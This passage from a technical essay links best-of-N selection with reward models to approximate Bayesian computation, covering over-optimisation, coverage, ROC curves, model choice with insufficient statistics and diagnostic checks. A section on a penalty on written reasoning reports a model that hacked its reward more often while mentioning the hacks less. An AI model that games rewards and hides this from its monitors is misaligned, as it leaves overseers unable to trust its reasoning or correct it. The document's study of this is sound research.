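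Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with AlpacaRM, a model trained on human preferences, as the gold judge. Their proxies were 44-million-parameter Pythia models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels corrupted. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell as N increased in best-of-N. In others the proxy was so poor that the best policy was not to select. These experiments measure disagreement between two models, so they would not detect any fault that AlpacaRM shares with its proxies.

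A more controlled test used 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. The true reward was set equal to the proxy score, except among the top scorers, where it fell as the score rose. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a tuned, softer version of best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version from about N = 50 onwards.

They also present a theorem that average true reward changes direction at most once as N increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the theorem always held, designers who saw quality fall after rising would know that it would not recover, and could stop increasing N.

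However, the theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose a response is good only if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-N gives a good response then rises, falls and rises again: it is 40% at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000. The result does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for many reward models, but checking it requires more than the scores.

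### Coverage and the cost of large N

A reward model can be accurate on almost every base response and still fail at large N. Suppose quality and scores both range from 0 to 1, and a reward model gives a perfect score to one worthless response in 10,000 but scores every other response correctly and below 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns one of the misjudged responses about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns one about 63% of the time.

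Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off in general. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on base responses. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as probable, so the mean squared error among its outputs is at most Nε². The average overestimate of quality is therefore at most √N ε. Against this, more draws give a better chance of finding a good response, which depends on the base model's *coverage* of the target:

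C = average over π* of π*(y)/π0(y)

Coverage is good when C is small. In the earlier example with honest and wrong answers, every answer in the target has a density ratio of 2.5, so C = 2.5. If only one base response in 100 is correct, and the target consists of the correct ones in their original proportions, C = 100.

For quality between 0 and 1, they prove that the average quality of best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most about

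C log(1/ε²)/N + √N ε

apart from constant factors. The first term falls with N and the second rises. With the best N, the guarantee is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. They also prove that any selection method can fall short by at least ¼√(Cε²) in the worst case. For fixed coverage and ε = 0.001, these rates correspond to roughly 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method, leaving aside constants.

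Coverage corresponds to prior mass near the observed statistic, which the convergence results for ABC require. If there is too little prior mass there, ABC accepts hardly any samples at a small tolerance, and the analyst can see that something is wrong. Best-of-N gives no such warning because it always returns a response, even when the base model produces no good ones for a prompt. It then returns whichever bad response the reward model rates highest.

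Huang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule that is less sensitive to extreme scores. It accepts responses with probability proportional to max(0, r − λ)/β, where λ is a cut-off that makes the resulting probabilities add up to one, so acceptance rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. This pessimistic rule attains the best possible rate if β is well chosen, and for any fixed β its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. At β = 0.1, it needs on the order of 10 draws instead of the exponential rule's 22,000, before a logarithmic factor. But the rule still depends only on the score, so it leaves the insufficiency error unchanged.

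They tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and N = 8,192. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
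| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Strict selection with the smallest reward model made the GSM8K answers worse than no selection, but with the other reward models even best-of-8,192 improved them. The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so many differences between best-of-N and the pessimistic method could be noise. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it uses the best β for each case but keeps N fixed.

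### Average quality or win rate?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is a poor method or just needs the right N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing how they measure success and the reward model's error. They judge a method by its *win rate*, the probability that its response is better than a random base response, with ties counting half. They judge the reward model by its *pairwise error*, roughly the share of pairs of base responses that it puts in the wrong order.

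| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error | Pairwise error |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures suit preference data better than mean squared error does. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the mean squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. Raters who only compare responses also don't give a numerical rating of quality for the reward model to match.

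However, the win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is. Suppose base answers to a medical question are all worth 0, and selected answers are worth 1 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the other 1%. The selected answers have a win rate of 99% but an average value of about −9. Designers worried about rare, severe failures should therefore prefer the average, if they can quantify the harm.

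Sriraman and Block prove that their assumptions can't control average quality. Even with tiny pairwise error and good coverage, any selection method can fall short of the target's average quality by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, the selected responses can achieve nearly all of the target's average quality, but the shortfall can still be large in absolute terms because quality is unbounded. The example is much less worrying if quality has a known upper limit.

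The choice of measure also affects the alternatives to best-of-N. Sriraman and Block show that, judged by win rate, the pessimistic rule can be worse than their own rule by an arbitrarily large factor. When responses are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both analyses find that best-of-N is close to optimal with a suitable N. That may be why Huang and colleagues saw only modest differences on mathematics problems. Neither win rate nor average quality gives a reason to preserve variety.

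N is still widely considered a bad way to control strictness, because it also controls the amount of computation. Sriraman and Block instead propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M. With M = 100, a designer who draws 10,000 responses picks at random from the top 100, and one who draws a million picks from the top 10,000, which is just as strict. As N grows, the output approaches the base distribution restricted to the top 1% of scores, and its guaranteed win rate does not fall.

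This makes selection more like ABC, where analysts often keep a fixed share of the simulations and run more simulations to get a more reliable answer. With more computation, the output's distribution then approaches a fixed one. But the designers still have to choose M, and that fixed distribution can be far from the target.

### Why early results mislead

Designers might hope to choose a strictness by trying small values of N and extrapolating. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show why this is unreliable for tasks where each response is right or wrong. They describe the scorer by its *ROC curve*, which plots the share of correct responses that pass a threshold, T, against the share of incorrect responses that pass, F, as the threshold varies. If a share p of base responses is correct, the accuracy of the accepted responses is

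Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

At a very strict threshold, both T and F are close to zero, and only their ratio matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, the accuracy of the accepted responses approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

Selection therefore multiplies the odds of a correct response by at most s in the limit. In the polish example, honest answers are three times as likely to be polished as wrong ones, so s = 3. With p = 0.4, the formula gives the same 67% ceiling as before. Reaching 99% from the same base model would require the highest scores to be about 149 times as common among honest answers as among wrong ones.

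Loose selection depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the scorer rejects only the worst responses. Best-of-2 depends on the whole curve, through the area A beneath it. Dorner and colleagues' formula for the gain in accuracy simplifies to

p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

Two scorers with the same area can therefore look identical at N = 2 but differ greatly at large N. Suppose that 40% of base responses are correct. One scorer recognises 60% of the correct responses with certainty and can't tell the rest from incorrect ones. Another recognises 60% of the incorrect responses with certainty and can't tell the rest from correct ones. Both have an area of 0.8.

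| N | Accuracy with the scorer that recognises correct responses | Accuracy with the scorer that recognises incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| 16 | 99.0% | 62.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 62.5% |

Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger version. If best-of-N accuracy with some scorer has a limit below 100%, then for any finite range of N there are two scorers that nearly match its accuracy throughout that range, but as N grows further, accuracy approaches 0% with one and 100% with the other. If a scorer's ROC curve is concave, meaning it never becomes steeper as it rises, accuracy cannot fall as N grows, but it can still plateau below 100%. So when responses are either right or wrong, over-optimisation in best-of-N requires a non-concave curve, where a band of incorrect responses scores higher than many correct ones.

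The same formulas show that, when the curve is concave, accepting responses above a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of draws. The two methods have the same limit. Best-of-N must return a response from every batch, even if none is good enough, whereas a threshold lets the designer keep drawing.

They sampled 1,000 responses to each of several GSM8K questions and estimated ROC curves from scores by Qwen3 and Llama models. The curves closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. When a small Qwen3 model answered all the GSM8K test questions, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at low N but noticeably differently at higher N. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this kind of analysis by showing how coverage and the ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the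 optimum.

### The cost of loose selection

Loose selection avoids the extreme tail, but it leaves the output close to the base distribution. If a rule accepts 90% of responses, the total variation distance between the accepted and base distributions is at most 0.1. In the four-answer example, the base distribution is 0.6 from the target, so any such rule leaves a distance of at least 0.5. Even a perfect honesty detector that discarded 10% of answers would raise the share of honest answers only from 40% to about 44%. Similarly, an ABC tolerance large enough to accept every simulation returns the prior.

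How much this matters depends on how far the output has to move. If designers are happy with the base model except for one dangerous response in 100, the target is 0.01 away, and discarding the lowest-scoring 1% reaches it exactly if the reward model gives the dangerous responses the lowest scores. The reward model doesn't need to identify the best responses. But if the dangerous responses' scores are distributed like everyone else's, discarding the bottom 10% leaves them as common as before.

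## Can reward scores tell a good model from one that only scores well?

Developers also use reward scores to choose between whole models. One way to pick the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from a training run is to sample responses from each, score them and compare the averages. The counterpart in ABC is *model choice*, in which an analyst uses summary statistics to decide which of several simulators produced the observed data. With an insufficient statistic, a parameter estimate usually becomes less precise but still improves with more data, whereas model choice can fail however much data the analyst collects.

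### How ABC chooses between models

To compare two models with ABC, an analyst picks one of them at random before each simulation, then proceeds as usual with that model. If both models are equally likely to be picked, the share of accepted simulations that came from model 1 estimates its posterior probability, and the ratio of model 1 acceptances to model 2 acceptances estimates the *Bayes factor* B₁₂. This is the probability of the observed data under model 1 divided by their probability under model 2, with each probability averaged over the prior for that model's parameters.

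*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) describes how biologists used ABC model choice to study the western corn rootworm, a North American maize pest that first reached Europe in the centre of the continent. The results pointed to at least three separate introductions from North America, whereas people had believed that the later outbreaks in Western Europe spread from Central Europe.

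Several members of the team had helped write a popular program for such analyses, but they warn against taking its probabilities at face value. As the tolerance goes to zero, the ratio of acceptances converges to B₁₂ˢ, the Bayes factor based only on the statistic S. This can be very different from B₁₂, the Bayes factor based on the full data.

Their derivation assumes the most favourable case, in which S is sufficient for the parameters of each model. The probability of the data D under model i then splits into two factors:

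p_i(D | θ_i) = g_i(D) p_i(S(D) | θ_i)

Here g_i(D) is the probability of the full data given the value of the statistic. Because S is sufficient within model i, g_i does not depend on θ_i, so it comes outside the average over the prior. Dividing the result for model 1 by the result for model 2 gives

B₁₂ = [g₁(D) / g₂(D)] × B₁₂ˢ

Sufficiency within each model ensures that neither g₁ nor g₂ depends on the parameters, but it does not make them equal. ABC leaves out their ratio, and neither more simulations nor a smaller tolerance can recover it.

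### Poisson or geometric?

Suppose n counts come from either a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant rate, or a geometric distribution, which describes the number of failures before a first success. In both cases, the sum of the counts is sufficient for the distribution's unknown parameter. But how a given sum is likely to be divided among the counts depends on the distribution. Under the Poisson, the division is like throwing balls at random into n boxes, so the counts tend to be fairly even. Under the geometric, every possible division is equally probable, so very uneven ones are more common.

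The table compares two sets of five counts, each set adding up to 5. It uses Robert and colleagues' priors, which are exponential with mean 1 for the Poisson rate and uniform for the geometric success probability. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the Poisson model.

| Counts | g₁ (Poisson) | g₂ (geometric) | Bayes factor from the sum | Exact Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0384 | 0.0079 | 1.47 | 7.1 |
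| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0079 | 1.47 | 0.06 |

The even counts favour the Poisson model by about 7 to 1, and the uneven ones favour the geometric model by about 17 to 1. An analyst who uses only the sum gets the same answer for both sets of counts.

Collecting more counts doesn't help. If their average converges to θ₀, the Bayes factor based on the sum converges to

(θ₀ + 1)² e^(−θ₀)

whichever model is true. (Robert and colleagues give this limit divided by θ₀, but the exact formulas for the two models lead to the version above. The two agree at θ₀ = 1.) At θ₀ = 1 the limit is 1.47, which is also the highest value it can take, so the sum can never provide more than weak support for the Poisson model in a large sample. At θ₀ = 10 the limit is about 0.0055. The analyst would then favour the geometric model by about 180 to 1, even if every count came from a Poisson distribution, because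 the exponential prior considers a Poisson rate near 10 so improbable.

The Poisson and geometric models are easy to tell apart from the full data. For 100 counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the logarithm of the exact Bayes factor averages about 8, which corresponds to odds in the thousands. Even the sample variance would help, since a Poisson distribution with mean 1 has variance 1 and a geometric distribution with the same mean has variance 2.

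Robert and colleagues prove a similar result for two normal distributions with the same unknown mean but different known variances. The sample mean is sufficient within each model, but the Bayes factor based on it converges to 1. An analyst who looked only at the sample mean could not tell a standard deviation of 0.1 from one of 10.

### How often ABC picked the wrong history

Realistic problems usually have no sufficient statistic, even within a single model. To see how much this matters, Robert and colleagues simulated genetic data for three populations and compared ABC's probabilities with estimates from importance sampling, which requires much more computation but approximates the likelihood of the full data.

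In the simpler setting, two populations split 60 generations ago, and a third branched off from one of them 30 generations ago. The two methods had to infer which one from each of 100 simulated data sets, which contained 15 individuals per population and five genetic markers. With 24 summary statistics, the methods rarely disagreed about which history was more probable, although ABC's probabilities were too close to 50%. With 15 statistics, they favored different histories in 12% of cases.

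In the harder setting, the third population was either a recent mixture of the other two or a branch of one of them, and the analysis had six unknown parameters. Even with all 24 statistics, the two methods reached opposite conclusions in 26% of cases.

When the team increased the data to 100 individuals per population and 50 markers, ABC chose the correct history in all or nearly all of 100 data sets. These experiments show that model choice with insufficient statistics can be unreliable on small data sets, but they do not reproduce the failure in the Poisson example, which more data does not fix.

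An earlier version of this work, *Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems* (Robert, Marin and Pillai, 2011), rejected ABC model choice outside one special family of models. The later paper treats ABC model choice as an exploratory tool and recommends simulating data from each model to count how often the method picks the wrong one. This error rate was 20% in the simpler genetic setting and 12.5% to 14.5% in the harder one, but it doesn't measure whether the reported probabilities are accurate.

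### Can a better statistic fix the comparison?

Didelot, Everitt and colleagues (2011) are more optimistic in *Likelihood-free estimation of model evidence*. They call a statistic sufficient for comparing two models if g₁ = g₂, and they give a way to find one. The analyst builds a larger model that contains both models as special cases. Any statistic that is sufficient for the larger model's parameters is then sufficient for comparing the two.

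For the Poisson and geometric models, this method adds the sum of log(y!) over all counts y. In the five-count example, the new statistic is 0 for the even counts and 4.8 for the uneven ones, so ABC with both statistics can tell them apart. Didelot and colleagues tested the two statistics together on 1,000 data sets of 100 counts each, and their estimates were close to the exact Bayes factors.

The method works well for *exponential families*, a class of distributions that have sufficient statistics of fixed length. Robert and colleagues object that most models that need ABC are outside this class. In their own application, Didelot and colleagues compared four histories of human population size using three statistics from Y chromosomes, which they acknowledge are not sufficient for either the parameters or the comparison. They describe a Bayes factor of 33 against a bottleneck, a temporary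 fall in population, as very strong evidence. But the full data could make that evidence much stronger or reverse it, and the analysis cannot show which.

In a later review, *Likelihood-free Model Choice*, Marin, Pudlo and colleagues (2015) point out that the exact posterior probabilities of the models are a sufficient statistic. One number would therefore be enough to choose between two models, but calculating it requires the likelihoods that ABC is meant to avoid. Similarly, the density ratio would be an ideal score for selecting responses, but it is unavailable.

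### When a statistic can separate two models

A statistic doesn't have to be sufficient to identify the right model eventually. Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, prove a weaker condition. Suppose that the observed statistic settles down to a value μ₀ as the data set grows. Each model can produce a range of such limits as its parameters vary. Under some technical assumptions:

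- If model 1 can produce μ₀ and model 2 can't, the Bayes factor based on the statistic grows without limit in favour of model 1.
- If both models can produce μ₀, the Bayes factor typically behaves like n^(−(d₁−d₂)/2), where d_i is roughly the number of dimensions of model i's parameters that the statistic can pin down.

When both models can produce μ₀, the analyst ends up choosing the one with fewer effective dimensions, regardless of which model is true. If d₁ = d₂, the Bayes factor never becomes decisive.

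Marin and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have variance 1 and an unknown mean. Either model can match the sample mean, median and variance, so ABC with these three statistics can't tell them apart. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the observations from their own median, converges to about 0.67 for normal data and 0.49 for Laplace data. With this statistic alone, ABC gives the correct model a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

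A wrong model can sometimes match a statistic if one of its parameters is changed. The average fourth power of Laplace data with mean zero converges to 6. A normal distribution with mean zero would give 3, but one with mean 0.68 also gives 6. Similarly, if the mutation rate is unknown in the simpler genetic setting, the wrong history can match the genetic distance between populations 1 and 3, or between populations 2 and 3, with a different rate. But one match requires doubling the rate and the other requires halving it, so only the two distances together can identify the right history.

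Marin and colleagues also turn the condition into a practical check. The analyst fits both models using the statistic, simulates new data from each, and tests whether the statistic's average differs between the two sets of simulated data. If it doesn't, the statistic is unsuitable for comparing the models.

### Language models with the same scores

None of these papers discusses language models, but the same algebra applies to them. Suppose that models A and B answer the same prompt, and let p_A(r) and p_B(r) be their distributions of scores. For N independent responses, the evidence that A rather than B wrote them is

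∏ π_A(y_i)/π_B(y_i) = ∏ p_A(r_i)/p_B(r_i) × ∏ π_A(y_i | r_i)/π_B(y_i | r_i)

The scores determine only the first product on the right. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, every factor in that product is 1, so no test based on the scores can tell the models apart better than guessing, however many responses the developers score.

The polish example has two models that reward scores cannot tell apart. Model A follows the target distribution, so all its answers are honest and half are polished. Model B is the base model after the best acceptance rule based on polish. Half of its answers are polished too, but only 48% are honest. The reward depends only on polish, so both models score 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who could recognise honesty would need very few answers to tell them apart. Ten honest answers, five of them polished, are about 4,000 times as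 probable under A as under B. On average, each answer from A provides 0.829 nats of evidence for A over B, which is the insufficiency error calculated earlier.

The best acceptance rule for an insufficient score reproduces the target's distribution of that score. Developers who apply this rule and then evaluate the result with the same score will therefore find no difference from the target, however large the insufficiency error is.

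Exact ties are probably rare. A more likely problem is that the less honest model scores clearly higher. A model that gives only polished answers, in the same proportions as the base model, has an average score of 1 but is honest only 67% of the time, while Model A, which is always honest, averages 0.5. Developers who choose by average score will pick the less honest model, and scoring more responses will only make them more confident in that choice.

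In approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a wrong model may happen to have a parameter value that reproduces the observed statistic. Training against a reward makes such a false match more likely because it searches for parameter values that produce high scores. The resulting model may therefore score as well as a good one without being good. Developers who choose checkpoints with the same reward model they trained against are especially exposed to this problem.

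The comparison with ABC is loose in some respects. An ABC analyst wants to know which model produced the data. Developers already know which checkpoint wrote each response and want to know which checkpoint is closer to the target, even if neither is very close. They also don't usually calculate Bayes factors, so the tendency to favour the model with fewer dimensions has no obvious counterpart when they compare average scores.

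Developers can also keep every score, which gives them more information than an analyst who knows only the sum of the counts. A model that scores 0 and 1 equally often has the same average as one that always scores 0.5, but a histogram shows the difference. The Poisson example is therefore closest to a comparison of average rewards. Developers can compare the scores prompt by prompt as well. Two models may have the same overall distribution because one does better on medical questions and the other on legal ones, and separate histograms would show this. If the distributions match on every prompt, though, the scores cannot distinguish the models on those prompts.

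### A penalty on written reasoning

In a training run at Google, a measure improved for the wrong reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could then improve its reward either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

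A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in terminology was. Of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The rest of the 61% drop could be because the model wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

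Over this run, the absence of such terms became weaker evidence of honest work. Someone who compared the first and last checkpoints by counting these terms would still have concluded that the later one was much better behaved. In the notation above, both the distribution of the measure and the distribution of responses given the measure, π(y | r), had changed, and the count could not show the change in π(y | r).

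Google also did a comparable run in which the scorer no longer received the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty caused more hacking, since hacking could have become more common anyway as training continued.

This case is closer to the checkpoint with only polished answers than to an exact tie, because the measure distinguished the two checkpoints but ranked them misleadingly. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model, and the misleading measure was a count of terms, not the output of a reward model. ABC has no counterpart to the penalty, since choosing a summary statistic does not change how a simulator behaves. Google could detect the discrepancy because it measured the solutions as well as the reasoning.

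## What do acceptance curves and calibration tests detect, and what do they miss?

ABC users have several checks that are good at exposing a loose tolerance or a model that cannot match the observed statistic, but most of these checks would not reveal that the statistic is insufficient. Developers can run similar checks on a reward model, and these have much the same weakness.

### Acceptance rate against tolerance

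An analyst can reuse one set of simulations to calculate the acceptance rate at many tolerances. If the model can match the observed statistic, the accepted values of each parameter cover a range roughly proportional to the tolerance h. With k unknown parameters, the acceptance rate is therefore roughly proportional to h^k, and plotting it against h^k gives a nearly straight line towards zero. (This applies while h is larger than the statistic's random error. Below that, the number of statistics determines how fast the rate falls.)

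If the model is incompatible with the observed statistic, the rate drops almost to zero while the tolerance is still positive, near ε*, the smallest distance that any parameter value can achieve. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau suggest plotting the curve and looking for this bend. Take their normal model with an unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1, which uses the sample mean and variance as statistics. If the true variance is 2, the simulated variance in a large sample is always off by about 1. A simulation then passes only if its mean is within √(h² − 1) of the observed mean. With a flat prior, the acceptance rates, relative to the rate at h = 2 under the correct model, are:

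| Tolerance h | True variance 1 (model correct) | True variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 56% |
| 1.1 | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |

The bend is harder to see in small samples. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau drew the curve for data sets of 100 observations with true variances from 1 to 1.89. The curve was fairly straight for variances up to about 1.33 and clearly bent above that, so the plot did not reveal the error when the model understated the variance by a quarter. To judge how much bending is normal, they recommend drawing the same curve for data simulated from the model.

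A straight line shows only that the model can match the chosen statistics. If the analyst used the sample mean alone, the line would be straight whatever the true variance was. It would also be straight if the model were correct and the analyst used the mean of only half the observations, even though the resulting posterior would have twice the correct variance.

### Plain against adjusted output

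Frazier, Robert and Rousseau's other check compares plain ABC with regression-adjusted ABC. The analyst calculates the posterior mean both ways and multiplies the difference by √n, where n is the number of observations. If the model is compatible and the tolerance is small enough, this quantity goes to zero as the data grow. If the model is incompatible, the two means generally converge to different values, so the quantity grows without limit. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the same quantity across data sets simulated from the assumed model.

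In the normal example, this check detected the wrong variance 96% of the time when the true variance was 2 and 99% of the time when it was 3. Comparing the posteriors' second and third moments instead gave 91% and 97%, and these rates varied more with the parameter value used to set the cut-off.

The check works here because the fitted slope contains estimation error. Under the assumed model, the sample variance gives no information about the mean, so with unlimited simulations its slope would be zero and the two outputs would agree. With only 250 accepted draws, the estimated slope is slightly wrong, and the adjustment multiplies it by a large mismatch in the variance, so the outputs differ. The check would be less dependable for a mismatch that barely affects the adjustment.

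*Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Frazier, Drovandi and Loaiza-Maya, 2020) shows the two outputs diverging in a second example, where a third of the observations come from a wider distribution than the model assumes. It also offers a more specific diagnostic, which adds an unknown offset to each simulated statistic, with a prior that favours offsets near zero. If the posterior for an offset moves away from zero, the model probably cannot reproduce that statistic. These diagnostics cannot detect a mismatch in features of the data that no statistic measures.

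Developers have no observed statistic to adjust towards, but they could run a similar comparison on quality. They would fit a line predicting independently judged quality from the score among loosely selected responses, extend it to a strict threshold, and compare the prediction with judged quality there. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a line fitted to ordinary scores would have predicted that quality would rise where it actually fell.

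### Acceptance curves for responses

In alignment, the acceptance rate at a threshold is the share of base model responses that score at or above it. The acceptance curve has no expected shape, because there is no observed value to match. It shows whether the base model can reach a given score and how many draws that takes, but not whether the responses that reach it are good.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives formulas that make the problem clear. Suppose that a share p of responses is correct, and that the filter accepts correct responses with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. Then

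share accepted = τp + f(1 − p)

share accepted and correct = τp

An acceptance rate of 10% could mean that 10% of responses are correct and the filter accepts exactly those. It could also mean that 1% are correct and the filter accepts all of them plus 9.1% of the wrong ones. With 100 draws, the second filter almost always accepts at least one response, but a randomly chosen accepted response has only a 10% chance of being correct.

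A more useful curve plots the independently judged quality of accepted responses against the threshold. Some recent papers report something close to it. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary conversations with users, plots accuracy on pairs of responses against the minimum difference in score, along with the share of pairs that meet that minimum. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) describes setting a threshold intended to pass a chosen share of incorrect responses, then measuring how many correct and incorrect responses pass on held-out problems. It also measures how well scores separate correct from incorrect responses on hard problems alone, where an average over all problems could hide poor separation.

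The top of the curve takes many draws to measure. To estimate a share near two thirds to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator has to judge about 340 responses above the threshold. If one response in 10,000 passes, collecting that many takes about 3.4 million draws.

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) presents a form of rejection sampling that does not use human judgement. It estimates the acceptance rate and the distance between the output and target distributions, so users can see how much closer they get to the target by accepting fewer samples. However, it requires a formula for the target, up to a constant. For a reward model, the available formula is π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), so a distance of zero would mean only that selection follows the reward exactly.

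Even a quality curve based on perfect judgements can look better than it should. In the polish example, the reward detects polish but not honesty. The curve rises from 40% honest answers to 67%, but it doesn't show that the honest, plain answers have disappeared.

### The probability of success at each score

When responses are either right or wrong, the average quality m(r) at score r is the probability that a response with that score is correct. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to use this probability when scoring takes little time or compute but checking takes a lot, as with a long test suite.

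For each problem, 512 responses were sampled, checked and sorted by reward score, and the share of correct responses was recorded at each rank. Averaged over 83 coding problems and 27 mathematics problems, higher-ranked responses were more likely to be correct, but individual problems varied more. The probability that a correct response outscored an incorrect one averaged 0.87 in coding and only 0.60 in mathematics, compared with 0.50 for chance. On about 8 of the mathematics problems, the reward did no better than chance, which the averaged curve does not show.

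If m(r) is known, it determines which responses are worth checking. Let c_g be the cost of generating and scoring a response and c_v the cost of checking one. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the cheapest way to find a correct response is to check each new response only if m(r) exceeds a break-even value τ, which satisfies

c_v × average of max(m(r) − τ, 0) = c_g × τ

The expected total cost is then c_v/τ, where τ is the break-even value and is unrelated to the acceptance probability above. In the polish example, m is 2/3 for polished answers and 2/7 for plain ones. If checking costs 10 and generating costs 1, τ is 0.5, so only polished answers are worth checking. Finding an honest answer then costs 20 on average, compared with 27.5 when checking every answer.

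Developers rarely know m(r) for a new prompt, so Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that assumes only that m(r) never falls as the score rises. It checks the highest-scoring candidates first and gradually increases the numbers of candidates and checks. On problems with at least one correct response, it always found one. The lowest-cost fixed policy that also always succeeded had a mean cost 2.9 times as high in mathematics and 5.5 times as high in coding.

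The probability m(r) averages over all responses with the same score. A value of 2/3 could mean that every polished answer has a two-thirds chance of being honest, or that two thirds are certainly honest and the rest are certainly wrong. Dughmi and colleagues consider policies that use only scores and check results, but they acknowledge that a response's content could also help, for example by revealing a syntax error before an expensive test.

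Checking doesn't solve the distribution problem either. In the polish example, the cheapest search returns only honest answers, but never a plain one.

Repeating part of the process can give a probability for each item instead of each score. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) does this for process reward models, which score partly finished solutions. A language model generates eight continuations from each partial solution, and the share that reach the correct answer estimates that partial solution's chance of success. Two partial solutions with the same score can therefore receive different estimates, but with eight continuations the standard error can be as large as 0.18. The approach doesn't work for finished answers because they have nothing left to continue.

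### Coverage tests

The coverage test of Prangle, Blum and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic tools for approximate Bayesian computation using the coverage property*, checks whether ABC's stated uncertainty is right. If it is, 95% credible intervals should contain the true parameter 95% of the time, and the same should hold at every other level. The test uses simulated data, for which the analyst knows the truth:

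1. Draw a parameter value θ₀ and simulate a data set from it.
2. Run ABC as if this data set were the real one.
3. Record the share of accepted values that lie below θ₀.
4. Repeat many times and check whether the recorded shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The shares cluster around 0.5 if the ABC posterior is too wide, and near 0 and 1 if it is too narrow. Prangle and colleagues recommend looking at a histogram as well as a test statistic, because in one case a standard test returned a p-value of 0.75 for shares that were visibly uneven.

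ABC can pass the calibration test while ignoring the data. If the tolerance is so large that ABC accepts everything, it returns the prior. When θ₀ also comes from the prior, it is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to fall at any position among the accepted values, and ABC passes. Similarly, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

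Prangle and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on simulated data sets that resemble the observed one, by default the 200 closest. The parameter values θ₀ that generated those data sets no longer follow the prior, so the prior fails the test as an estimate of the posterior. The exact posterior still passes, because selecting data sets by their content does not change the distribution of θ₀ given the data.

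In a re-examination of a 2012 study of human population history with nine unknown parameters per model, plain ABC failed the coverage test for almost every parameter. After regression adjustment, coverage was approximately right for most of them. This is consistent with the poor coverage of regression adjustment under incompatibility, because the test data come from the assumed model. A coverage test therefore can't reveal that the real data came from a different process.

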